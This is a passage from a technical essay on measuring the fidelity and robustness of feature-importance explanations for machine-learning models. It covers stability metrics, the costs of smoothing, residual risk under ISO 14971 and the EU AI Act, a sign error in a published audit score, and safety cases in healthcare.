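Here $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class, the raw score before the model converts it to a probability. Their metric, OSR, is the average distance between the explanation of $x$ and the explanations of similar inputs. To create those inputs, they train a small image generator for each image on about 1,500 copies of that image. The training favors outputs that look like the original, get the same class and have a suitable logit.

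Kiourti and colleagues tested eight explainers on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. For each dataset they used one accurate network and one that they had stopped training early (83.9% and 56.9% accuracy on the photographs). An earlier sensitivity metric ranked the explainers differently for the two networks. On the photographs, it put Integrated Gradients last for the accurate network and fourth for the other. OSR ranked the explainers in the same order for both networks on every dataset, which they take as evidence that it measures the explainer and not the model.

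That evidence is weaker than it looks. OSR uses raw distances, so halving all of an explainer's numbers also halves its score. If some explainers produce larger numbers than others, their order could stay the same across networks for that reason alone. The value of $\delta$ is also large. The images shown in the paper use $\delta=5$, and if the other logits stay fixed, a difference of 5 in the predicted class's logit changes the odds of that class by a factor of about 148.

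In the max example, the outputs at $(1.00,0.99)$ and $(0.99,1.00)$ are identical, so the two inputs count as similar however strict $\delta$ is, and OSR would penalise the gradient for a correct change. Requiring similar outputs is an improvement because it removes comparisons between different predictions, but two inputs can get the same output for different reasons, so the explanation may still be right to change.

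In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Ilaria Vascotto and colleagues instead make the perturbations realistic. They group similar records into small clusters and represent each cluster by one real record. To perturb a case, they move its numerical features about 5% of the way towards the representative of a nearby cluster. If an applicant has an income of €30,000 and debts of €10,000, and the representative has €40,000 and €16,000, the perturbed applicant has roughly €30,500 and €10,300. Income and debt move together, as they do in real data, whereas independent noise might raise one and lower the other. The researchers discard any perturbed case whose predicted class changes.

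They explain each case with three explainers designed for neural networks, merge the feature rankings, and calculate the average rank correlation between the case's merged ranking and those of about 100 perturbed cases. They call an explanation robust if this average is at least 0.80, and add a warning if the case passes but similar cases tend to fail. The results don't cover LIME and SHAP, the two most popular explainers, which they leave out because they consider both known to be unstable.

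On the census income data, 63.4% of explanations were robust, 7.1% got the warning and 29.5% failed. But the results depended heavily on how they merged the explainers. On a set of wine records, 7.5% of explanations were robust with their own method and 56.5% with a simple average. On a mushroom dataset, 98.8% of explanations failed even though every network they trained on it was perfectly accurate, so a failed stability test is not a sign of a bad model. They attribute the high failure rate to using the same threshold for every dataset.

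To test their stability score, they trained three networks of similar accuracy on each dataset, expecting the networks to disagree more often about cases with unstable explanations. The table shows how often at least one network disagreed, with the warned cases counted as stable. The AUC is the chance that a case on which the networks agree has a higher stability score than one on which they disagree, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

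| Dataset | Disagreement, stable explanations | Disagreement, unstable explanations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 17.8% | 43.6% | 0.66 |
| Census income | 6.2% | 19.3% | 0.70 |
| Bank marketing | 4.0% | 9.7% | 0.67 |
| Ocean regions | 14.8% | 19.7% | 0.52 |
| White wine | 5.9% | 7.6% | 0.48 |
| Beans | 4.6% | 4.4% | 0.57 |
| Cancer | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.73 |

On the home-equity data, an unstable explanation was a strong warning. In more than four out of ten such cases, an equally accurate network would have made a different decision, so a lender could reasonably send them to a member of staff. On the beans and cancer data, networks disagreed no more often on the unstable cases than on the stable ones, though the cancer test had only 50 cases.

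Realistic perturbations did not always work better than random ones either. On the census data, random noise gave an AUC of 0.83.

The unstable explanations may still have been correct, because networks tend to disagree near the boundary between two classes, where a correct explanation may also change quickly. Vascotto and colleagues' test can pick out predictions that deserve a second look, which is useful even if the explanation describes the model perfectly.

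### What smoothing costs

If some instability is unwanted, the obvious remedy is to average it away. SmoothGrad does this for the gradient, and Yeh and colleagues analysed the same operation for any explainer. With a weighting $k$ that is highest near the input, the smoothed explanation is

$$\Phi_k(f,x)=\int\Phi(f,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

They prove that its max-sensitivity is never higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original explanations nearby, so a sharp jump that affects only a few neighbours mostly disappears.

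The effect on fidelity is less certain. Their second theorem states that

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k,f,x)\ \le\ \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

The integral is the average infidelity of the unsmoothed explanations nearby. $C_1$ is small if the model's response to the perturbation varies little across the neighbourhood compared with the explanation's errors. $C_2$ is at most 1, and is small if errors at different points cancel out. If $C_1=0.01$ and $C_2=0.5$, the fraction is 0.625, so smoothing guarantees an infidelity at least 37.5% below the local average. The paper states the theorem for $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. But the denominator is positive only when $C_1$ is below $1/4$, so the guarantee covers fewer cases than the paper suggests.

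The max example shows both outcomes. Suppose we replace the gradient at $(1.00,0.99)$ with its average over a square that extends a distance $r$ in each direction. The table shows how the smoothed gradient performs for a small change and for removing one feature at random.

| Radius $r$ | Smoothed gradient | Lipschitz ratio | Implied drop if $x_1$ falls by 0.005 (actual: 0.005) | Infidelity under single removal |
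|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 100 | 0.0050 | 0.490 |
| 0.01 | (0.875, 0.125) | 75 | 0.0044 | 0.382 |
| 0.05 | (0.595, 0.405) | 19 | 0.0030 | 0.251 |
| 0.5 | (0.51, 0.49) | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.243 |

Smoothing makes the explanation steadily more stable. It also halves the infidelity under single removal, but it makes the explanation much less accurate for small changes, where it was exact before. This is consistent with the theorem. With $r=0.05$ and single removals, $C_1$ is about 0.001 at this input, so the guarantee applies. For very small changes, the gradient follows the model's response almost exactly, which brings $C_1$ close to 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

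Sarpong and Commey reach the same conclusion in general terms. They argue that the tension is between fidelity to the model at the input and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood, and that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed. A trade-off appears only when someone wants one list to have both kinds of fidelity.

Sometimes it is clearly better to explain how a function behaves around an input than at the exact point. Yeh and colleagues describe a function whose output rises in a series of short ramps, where $a$ and $b$ alternate as the only feature that matters. At $(20,11.9)$ the output is 16 and the gradient gives $b$ no importance. Raising $b$ to 12.1 moves the input onto the next ramp, where the gradient gives $b$ all of the importance, but few readers would want to know which ramp the input is on. Raising $b$ to 15.9 brings the output to 18. The gradient at the starting point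 predicts no change, while the average gradient over many ramps is close to $(0.5,0.5)$ and correctly predicts the rise of 2.

Deep networks may resemble this function more than they resemble a maximum. Sarpong and Commey describe a problem known as shattering, in which gradients come to look like random noise as networks get deeper. Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing reduced the gradient's sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 on handwritten digits. Smoothing had less effect on photographs. On one set, the gradient's sensitivity stayed at 1.15 and its infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94.

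Too much smoothing can raise infidelity while still lowering sensitivity, so a developer who tuned the radius on sensitivity alone would keep increasing it. When Yeh and colleagues increased the radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on the digits, infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, while sensitivity kept falling. The max function shows the same pattern at $(1.00,0.50)$. Infidelity under single removal starts at 0.125, falls to 0.025 at a radius of about 2.4, and then climbs slightly, towards 0.031, as the radius grows and the explanation approaches a constant $(0.5,0.5)$.

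Kiourti and colleagues seem to have found a harsher trade-off, since SmoothGrad was the second most robust explainer in their tests but had the lowest fidelity. However, their fidelity metric is the correlation measure described earlier, which adds up the importances of the removed pixels. SmoothGrad normally gives slopes, which must be multiplied by the size of the change before they are added. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, which scored higher on fidelity, already include that multiplication. Yeh and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of explanation directly, so the difference in units may account for some of the apparent trade-off.

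Averaging a model's gradients over many noisy copies of an input produces the gradient of a smoothed model, which averages the original model's outputs over those copies. SmoothGrad therefore gives the exact gradients of a model that the bank doesn't use. The bank could remove this mismatch by making its decisions with the smoothed model, if that model is accurate enough.

Changing the model can improve both metrics at once. If a model's slope changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the gradient's max-sensitivity within radius $r$ is at most $Lr$, and its infidelity has an upper bound that falls with $L$. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained to resist adversarial changes. Such training tends to reduce $L$. The gradient's sensitivity was 2.32 for the ordinary network and 0.21 for the adversarially trained one, and its infidelity was 2.42 and 0.36,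 respectively. Some of the improvement in infidelity may be due to scale, because the metric is in squared units of output, so a network whose output moves less will get a lower score even if its explanations are no better.

### Which kinds of instability are defects

Robustness can refer to reruns, small input changes, retraining or manipulation, and instability means something different in each case.

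Differences between reruns are always a defect, because the model, the input and the question are all the same. When Shapley values are sampled in the max example, one random feature order gives $x_1$ a contribution of either 1.00 or 0.01. The average over $M$ orders has a standard deviation of $0.495/\sqrt{M}$, which fits the general rule Sarpong and Commey give, that variance falls in proportion to $1/M$. With 100 orders, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05, and $x_1$ wrongly ranks second in 46% of runs. Getting the ranking right in about 98% of runs would take roughly 39,000 orders, and reporting the two features as tied would take less computation.

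Some developers fix the random seed so that every run gives the same list. This hides the error without reducing it, and an applicant who gets the same wrong list twice is no better off. Reporting how much the list varies across several seeds would be more honest.

Whether an explanation should stay stable under small input changes depends on what it is meant to explain, as the max example showed. A lender who wants to tell applicants what a slightly higher income would do should accept a jump in the explanation if it reflects a real change in the model's behaviour. But if the lender wants to summarise what made up the whole score, they should not use an explainer whose output jumps when the score barely moves. If two nearly identical applicants get different reasons and both are correct, there may still be a problem with the model, and smoothing the explanations would hide it from the applicants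 without fixing it.

Retraining changes the model, so the old and new explanations can differ and both be right. If a bank's records contain both monthly and annual income, one training run may produce a model that relies on the monthly figure, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on the annual one. An explainer that gave the same explanation for both would be wrong about at least one of them. The bank can check whether the models differ in this way by changing only the monthly figure and running both. If only one score changes, the difference between the explanations is warranted.

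How much instability across models matters depends on the reader. A rejected applicant needs to know about the model that rejected her, even if another model would have used different features. A scientist trying to learn which genes cause a disease should treat the instability as a warning, because the data evidently support more than one answer. A stable list from a single model would mislead her, and it would be better to train many models and report how often each gene appears in their lists.

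An explanation can be accurate and still deceive the reader if someone has manipulated the input. If someone moves an input from $(1.00,0.99)$ to $(0.99,1.00)$, the new gradient is correct for the new input but a poor guide to the original one. An auditor who suspects such manipulation has good reason to prefer a smoothed explanation, even if it is somewhat less accurate for small changes to the input.

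Stability doesn't provide this protection if the developer has tampered with the model. Vascotto and colleagues cite Anders and colleagues' result that, for any classifier, someone can build another that behaves the same on the data seen so far but has biased explanations. An auditor would learn more by changing the applicant's postcode and checking whether the decision changes.

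## How the choice of metric changes the residual risk

A bank that tests its explanations before sending them to applicants will still send some misleading ones, because no test catches them all. Safety engineers call the risk that remains after such precautions the residual risk. The bank's choice of metric affects both the size of this risk and how accurately the bank can estimate it.

### Residual risk in ISO 14971 and the AI Act

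ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. As Elia and colleagues summarise it, a manufacturer works out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, then adds risk controls and repeats the assessment. The residual risk is what remains after the controls, and the manufacturer must also count any new risks they create. The manufacturer compares the total with the criteria in its risk management plan. If the total is still too high and further controls are impracticable, it can weigh the risk against the benefits of using the device.

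The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk AI systems. *Article 3* (European Commission) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Its original list of definitions doesn't include residual risk, but *Article 9* (European Commission) uses the term. It requires the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to be "judged to be acceptable", but doesn't set an acceptable level.

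Providers, the organisations that develop a system, must first reduce its risks through design as far as is technically feasible. They must then control the risks they can't eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training. They must also define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them.

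Article 9 does not mention explanations, but other articles require them. Sovrano and colleagues read the duties on technical documentation, instructions for use, human oversight and explanations to affected people as requiring both fidelity and robustness. On their reading, only explanations to affected people must also be sparse, and only the technical documentation must be detailed. They also note that no metrics for these properties work for every explainer, so a provider that accepts their reading still has to choose which metrics to use.

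None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review lists credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must also publish guidance and a template for monitoring systems after release, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists forthcoming guidelines on combining Article 9 with the risk management that other EU laws require, which matters to makers of medical devices.

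### From a misleading explanation to harm

A misleading explanation causes harm only if it passes the bank's test, someone relies on it, and that person then makes a worse decision. This happens to the applicant who wastes a year paying off her debt when the model relied on her postcode. In a hospital, a heatmap over the wrong part of a scan could likewise lead to an untreated tumour.

Fidelity and robustness metrics can interrupt this sequence only at the test, but other controls can interrupt it at other points. For example, the bank could show the applicant what the model would decide if she had no debt, or ask a member of staff to check the reason before the applicant acts on it.

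A test can also make harm more likely by increasing trust. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 explanations mislead, and that half of all readers rely on the explanation they get, so 100 people rely on a misleading one. (The numbers here and in the detector calculation below are invented.) The bank introduces a test that catches 30% of the misleading explanations, and labels the ones that pass as "validated". The other 140 misleading explanations pass, and if the label raises reliance to 80%, 112 people rely on them. The test would have to catch more than 37.5% of the misleading explanations to bring that number below the original 100. ISO 14971's rule about counting new risks from controls applies here.

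### How MQG4AI records doubts about a metric

Each design decision in the MQG4AI template has a record with an "Evaluation" field for open questions and possible drawbacks. Elia and colleagues say these entries can be a basis for analysing residual risk. Another field links the decision to the risks it creates or controls. For the fidelity-robustness score, this is the risk of unfaithful explanations.

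This link is useful, but they don't give a method for using it. The record has no field for the probability that a misleading explanation passes or the severity of the harm it could do, and no rule for when a doubt should prevent a release.

Their own entry for the score also shows how a risk manager could miss caveats by reading only the "Evaluation" field. That field mostly gives reasons for choosing the two metrics and lists the models tested. The assumptions that an average represents the individual explanations, and that stability across test sets will carry over to new data, are in a different field, and the admission that the metrics may not be optimal is in a third.

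### A metric as an imperfect detector

We can estimate the residual risk by treating a metric like a medical screening test, which misses some misleading explanations and wrongly rejects some sound ones. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 explanations mislead, and that the metric catches 70% of them but rejects 10% of the 800 sound ones. It then passes 60 misleading explanations and 720 sound ones, so 7.7% of the explanations that readers see still mislead.

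The bank then adds a second test, which wrongly rejects another 10% of the sound explanations. The result depends on whether the second test catches the misleading explanations that the first one missed.

| Tests used | Misleading explanations shown | Sound explanations shown | Share that mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One test | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| Two tests, the second catching half of the remaining 60 | 30 | 648 | 4.4% |
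| Two tests, the second blind to the same 60 | 60 | 648 | 8.5% |

In general, if a share $p$ of all explanations mislead, and a test catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly rejects a share $w$ of the others, the share of passed explanations that mislead is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-w)}.$$

Among explanations that pass a first test, a second test lowers the share that are misleading only if it rejects a larger fraction of the misleading ones than of the sound ones. Two deletion tests with the same baseline are likely to miss the same cases, so the second may catch few that the first missed. A different kind of test can catch more. In López González's thesis, only the test that removed features and retrained the model cast doubt on LIME's explanations of the census models.

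The residual risk also depends on what the bank does with rejected explanations. If it reruns the explainer until every applicant has an explanation that passes, and each run is an independent draw, about 77 people get a misleading explanation instead of 60. The calculation also assumes that the bank tests each explanation separately. The MQG4AI score rates an explainer on a whole model, so if the explainer passed, the bank would release all 1,000 explanations, including the 200 misleading ones.

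Two tests with the same catch rate can leave very different amounts of harm. Suppose 180 of the 200 misleading explanations swap two minor reasons, each costing an applicant €10 in wasted effort, and the other 20 hide the model's reliance on postcode, each costing an applicant €5,000. One test catches 140 of the minor errors and none of the serious ones. Another catches 120 of the minor errors and all 20 serious ones. Both catch 70%, but if every applicant acts on her explanation, the errors the first test misses cost €100,400 in total, and those the second misses cost €600.

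A robustness test that reruns the explainer could resemble the first of these, because closely ranked features often swap places between runs, while a postcode that the explainer consistently hides stays hidden. Changing the applicant's postcode and rerunning the model would be more like the second.

None of these tests makes readers better at understanding a correct explanation. If 5% of readers misunderstand a sound explanation, the 720 explanations that pass the first test will mislead another 36 people. In the earlier example of the ill woman, even with a better fidelity metric, a clinician could take the importance of her sex to mean that women are more likely to have the disease.

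The bank also has to estimate the numbers in the calculation. It doesn't know that 200 explanations mislead, only that its test rejected 220 of 1,000. If it knows the test's two error rates, it can work backwards:

$$p=\frac{0.22-w}{s-w}=\frac{0.22-0.10}{0.70-0.10}=0.20.$$

But suppose the test catches only 50% of misleading explanations. The same 220 rejections would then mean that 300 explanations are misleading and 150 of them passed, so 19.2% of the passed explanations are misleading, rather than 7.7%. When an MQG4AI record includes a doubt like this, a team could use the same calculation to estimate a range for the residual risk.

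### A Trust Score with the wrong sign

In one real audit method, much depends on a single sign in a formula. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict levels of chronic malnutrition in Madagascar's 23 regions from 83 features, such as rainfall and rice production. They had only 253 records. They explained 30 test cases with SHAP and LIME and gave each combination of model and explainer a "Trust Score", the average of its robustness and fidelity.

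Their robustness score compares each explanation with explanations of ten slightly noisy copies of the input. Their fidelity score replaces the $k$ top-ranked features with their averages and compares the new output, $f(x_{\setminus k})$, with the original:

$$F_k=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon}.$$

The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. They average the result over five values of $k$, from 3 to 82.

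If removing the top-ranked features changes nothing, the fraction is 0 and $F_k$ is 1, so an explanation gets the highest score for listing features that don't matter. The paper's text describes the opposite, with a score near 1 meaning that removing the top features "noticeably shifts the prediction".

The published fidelity scores follow the formula rather than the text. For LIME on the neural network, fidelity falls from 0.984 when three features are removed to 0.734 when 82 are. Removing nearly every feature should change the output more than removing three, so a lower score must mean a larger change. Removing LIME's top three features therefore changed the output by 1.6% on average, while removing SHAP's changed it by 16.1%. Yet Ralinirina and colleagues take LIME's 0.984 as evidence that its top three features are important to the network.

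Replacing each $F_k$ with $1-F_k$ gives the score the text describes. The last two columns of the table are recalculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper. Each equals the published Trust Score plus 0.5, minus the average fidelity. "Regularised" means the model was trained with limits that discourage overfitting.

| Model | SHAP, published | LIME, published | SHAP, sign reversed | LIME, sign reversed |
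|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.850 | 0.756 | 0.552 | 0.443 |
| XGBoost | 0.799 | 0.640 | 0.679 | 0.519 |
| Neural network | 0.729 | 0.812 | 0.465 | 0.427 |
| Random forest, regularised | 0.871 | 0.771 | 0.551 | 0.441 |
| XGBoost, regularised | 0.836 | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.470 |
| Neural network, regularised | 0.807 | 0.835 | 0.441 | 0.428 |

For the neural network, LIME has better published scores than SHAP, but SHAP does better when the sign is reversed. The same switch occurs for the regularised network, by a smaller margin, while SHAP does better on the tree-based models with either sign. Ralinirina and colleagues also report that regularisation improved all six Trust Scores, but with the sign reversed, it clearly improves none of them.

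Thirty cases are too few to establish that SHAP is better for the network. But the error matters more than the small gap between 0.465 and 0.427 suggests. In the published scores, LIME beats SHAP on both robustness and fidelity, so it would win under any weighting. With the sign reversed, SHAP wins whenever fidelity counts for more than about 27% of the total. An official who followed the published score could plan food aid around features that hardly affect the network's predictions.

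The score is still unreliable after its sign is reversed. SHAP on XGBoost then comes first, even though SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero in some of those cases. To calculate robustness, Ralinirina and colleagues added $10^{-10}$ to each importance and rescaled the list to sum to 1, which turns a list of zeros into an even split across all 83 features. If the noisy copies also get zeros, the explanation looks perfectly stable, just like the constant list described earlier.

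The fidelity of XGBoost's explanations also stayed at about 0.62 whether the test removed 3 features or 82. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to an overconfident model and conclude that the metric can no longer distinguish good explanations from bad ones. But the same numbers would appear if the model relied on three features or fewer and both explainers had ranked them in the top three. Also removing three random features could have distinguished these possibilities. If that changed the output as much as removing the top three, the ranking would be uninformative.

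Testing the metric on a simple model whose correct explanation is known would have exposed the sign error. For the model $f=x_1$ at $(1,1)$, where both features have an average of zero, an explanation that correctly ranks $x_1$ first gets a fidelity of 0, because removing $x_1$ lowers the output from 1 to 0. An explanation that wrongly ranks $x_2$ first gets a fidelity of 1, because removing $x_2$ doesn't change the output.

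A reversed metric can be worse than none. If the bank's invented test passed the explanations it should reject and rejected those it should pass, readers would see 140 misleading explanations and 80 sound ones, so 64% would be misleading, compared with 20% without a test.

### A procedure for choosing and checking metrics

The following steps combine precautions from law, standards and research. Each has some published support, but the sequence as a whole is an untested proposal.

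1. State who will use the explanation, what they will decide, and what harm a misleading one could do. For the bank, the user is a rejected applicant deciding what to change, and the harm is a wasted year. Article 9 requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. An applicant who takes a list of importances as advice seems easy to foresee.

2. Choose metrics that would detect an explanation likely to cause that harm. If the applicant will act on the main reason, the bank should change that feature, rerun the model and check whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem supports starting from the task in this way, and Elia and colleagues also recommend matching metrics to the requirements of each use.

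3. Validate each metric on known answers to estimate how often it catches misleading explanations and how often it rejects sound ones. The bank could deliberately damage some correct explanations and see how many the metric catches. The sample has to be large enough. If a metric catches 28 of 40 damaged explanations, its catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%. In the earlier example, with the false rejection rate held at 10%, that range means that between 4% and 15% of the passed explanations mislead.

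4. Repeat the evaluation with other metrics and settings, especially ones likely to fail on different cases. The experiments by Han and colleagues support this step, since merely switching from zeros to random noise changed which explainers did best. If two sound metrics disagree about an explanation, the bank should find out why instead of averaging the scores.

5. Record what none of the metrics covers, who could be harmed and how badly. The bank can then compare the remaining risk with limits that it set before the tests. The record should include the chance that applicants misunderstand a correct explanation, which the bank can estimate only by testing explanations with people.

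6. Monitor explanations in use. The bank could take a random sample of the explanations it has sent, change the features they name and rerun the model. If it finds no misleading explanations among 100, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% mislead in the way this check detects.

The law most clearly supports stating the harm, judging the remaining risk and monitoring the system. Steptoe notes that after the Omnibus, providers of high-risk systems must still have a monitoring system and plan. Article 9 requires them to use the monitoring data to look for other risks.

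Elia and colleagues would recalculate their score whenever the team retrains the model on new data. That is sensible but not enough, because new kinds of applicants can arrive while the model stays the same.

Validating metrics on known answers has the weakest support, because a catch rate measured on a simple model may be too optimistic for a complex one. Testing the metrics on damaged explanations of the real model avoids that problem, but covers only the kinds of damage the bank thought to include.

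Fidelity and robustness also appear in technical standards. Elia and colleagues report that a 2024 guide to explainable AI from the engineering organisation IEEE includes both fidelity and a measure of how much small disturbances change an explanation. They also describe the European Commission's request for standards in ten areas, including risk management, transparency and robustness.

### Safety cases in healthcare

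Hospitals and their suppliers can already organise such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) examines what explanations can add to a safety case. Its example is a model that helps doctors decide when to take intensive-care patients off a ventilator.

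Jia and colleagues use importance lists as evidence that a model relies on clinically meaningful factors. Clinicians judge whether the ranking agrees with medical knowledge. Counterfactual explanations provide evidence about the model's stability, because a model is harder to fool if its input has to change a lot before its prediction changes. They conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot assure safety by themselves.

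A safety case also shows where the choice of metric matters. Suppose a hospital claims that its model relies on valid clinical factors and offers a SHAP list as evidence. The list supports the claim only if it matches the model, so the hospital adds the result of a fidelity test. That result means little without evidence, from cases where the correct answer is known, that the test can detect misleading lists for this kind of model. If the hospital has no such evidence, the safety case exposes a gap that a reviewer can ask about and that a single score of 0.93 would hide.

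The harm a misleading explanation can do also depends on when someone uses it. In a clinic, it might lead to a wrong decision about one patient, but in a safety case it might persuade a hospital to approve a model that relies on the wrong factors, which could harm every patient the model assesses. Using explanations in safety cases therefore justifies stricter tests.

In the clinical check, clinicians might reject a good model because it uses a suppressor variable, such as sex in the earlier hospital example. The safety case would need to explain separately why the model uses that variable.

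Jia and colleagues say developers should regenerate explanations after every update to the model. A thorough safety case would also repeat the fidelity tests, since a metric that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. They acknowledge that explainability is less obvious to measure than performance, so a safety case makes the uncertainty about metrics easier to see but does not remove it.

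### Costs and models that need no explainer

One objection is that a small lender may not have the staff to build test cases with known answers, run several metrics and test explanations with applicants. Additional tests also bring diminishing returns. In the detector example, the first test catches 140 misleading explanations and wrongly rejects 80 sound ones, or about 0.6 sound explanations rejected for each misleading one caught. The better of the two second tests catches 30 and wrongly rejects 72, or 2.4 for each one caught.

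Even if the second test took no effort to run, it would be worthwhile only if a misleading explanation did more than 2.4 times as much harm as the loss of a sound one. That is plausible when a misleading explanation could lead to a wasted year or a missed diagnosis, but less so for a film recommendation. The effort put into testing should therefore depend on the harm identified in the first step. Some checks are quick enough to run whatever the stakes. Testing a metric on a model with two features takes a few minutes and would have revealed the reversed sign in the Trust Score.

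The bank could also avoid the problem by using a model that people can read directly. A scorecard that adds or subtracts points for income and debt needs no separate explainer, because the points show how each score is calculated. Elia and colleagues prefer such models where possible and say that evaluation can then focus mostly on the model's performance. Jia and colleagues also prefer an interpretable model if it performs about as well as an opaque one.

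If the interpretable model performs worse, the bank has to compare the harm from its additional wrong decisions with the harm from misleading explanations. Suppose that half of the 60 people who receive a misleading explanation rely on it, and that one in five of those suffers a loss, so six people are harmed. If the harms are equally severe and the interpretable model eliminates misleading explanations, it would be safer overall if it made three more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants, but not if it made ten more.

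Interpretable models don't eliminate every misleading explanation, either. Jia and colleagues warn that even these models can be hard to understand when they have many features or very different kinds of features. A scorecard also needs a baseline before the bank can say which feature lost an applicant the most points. Clinicians could misread even a model as simple as the hospital's, $x_1-x_2$.
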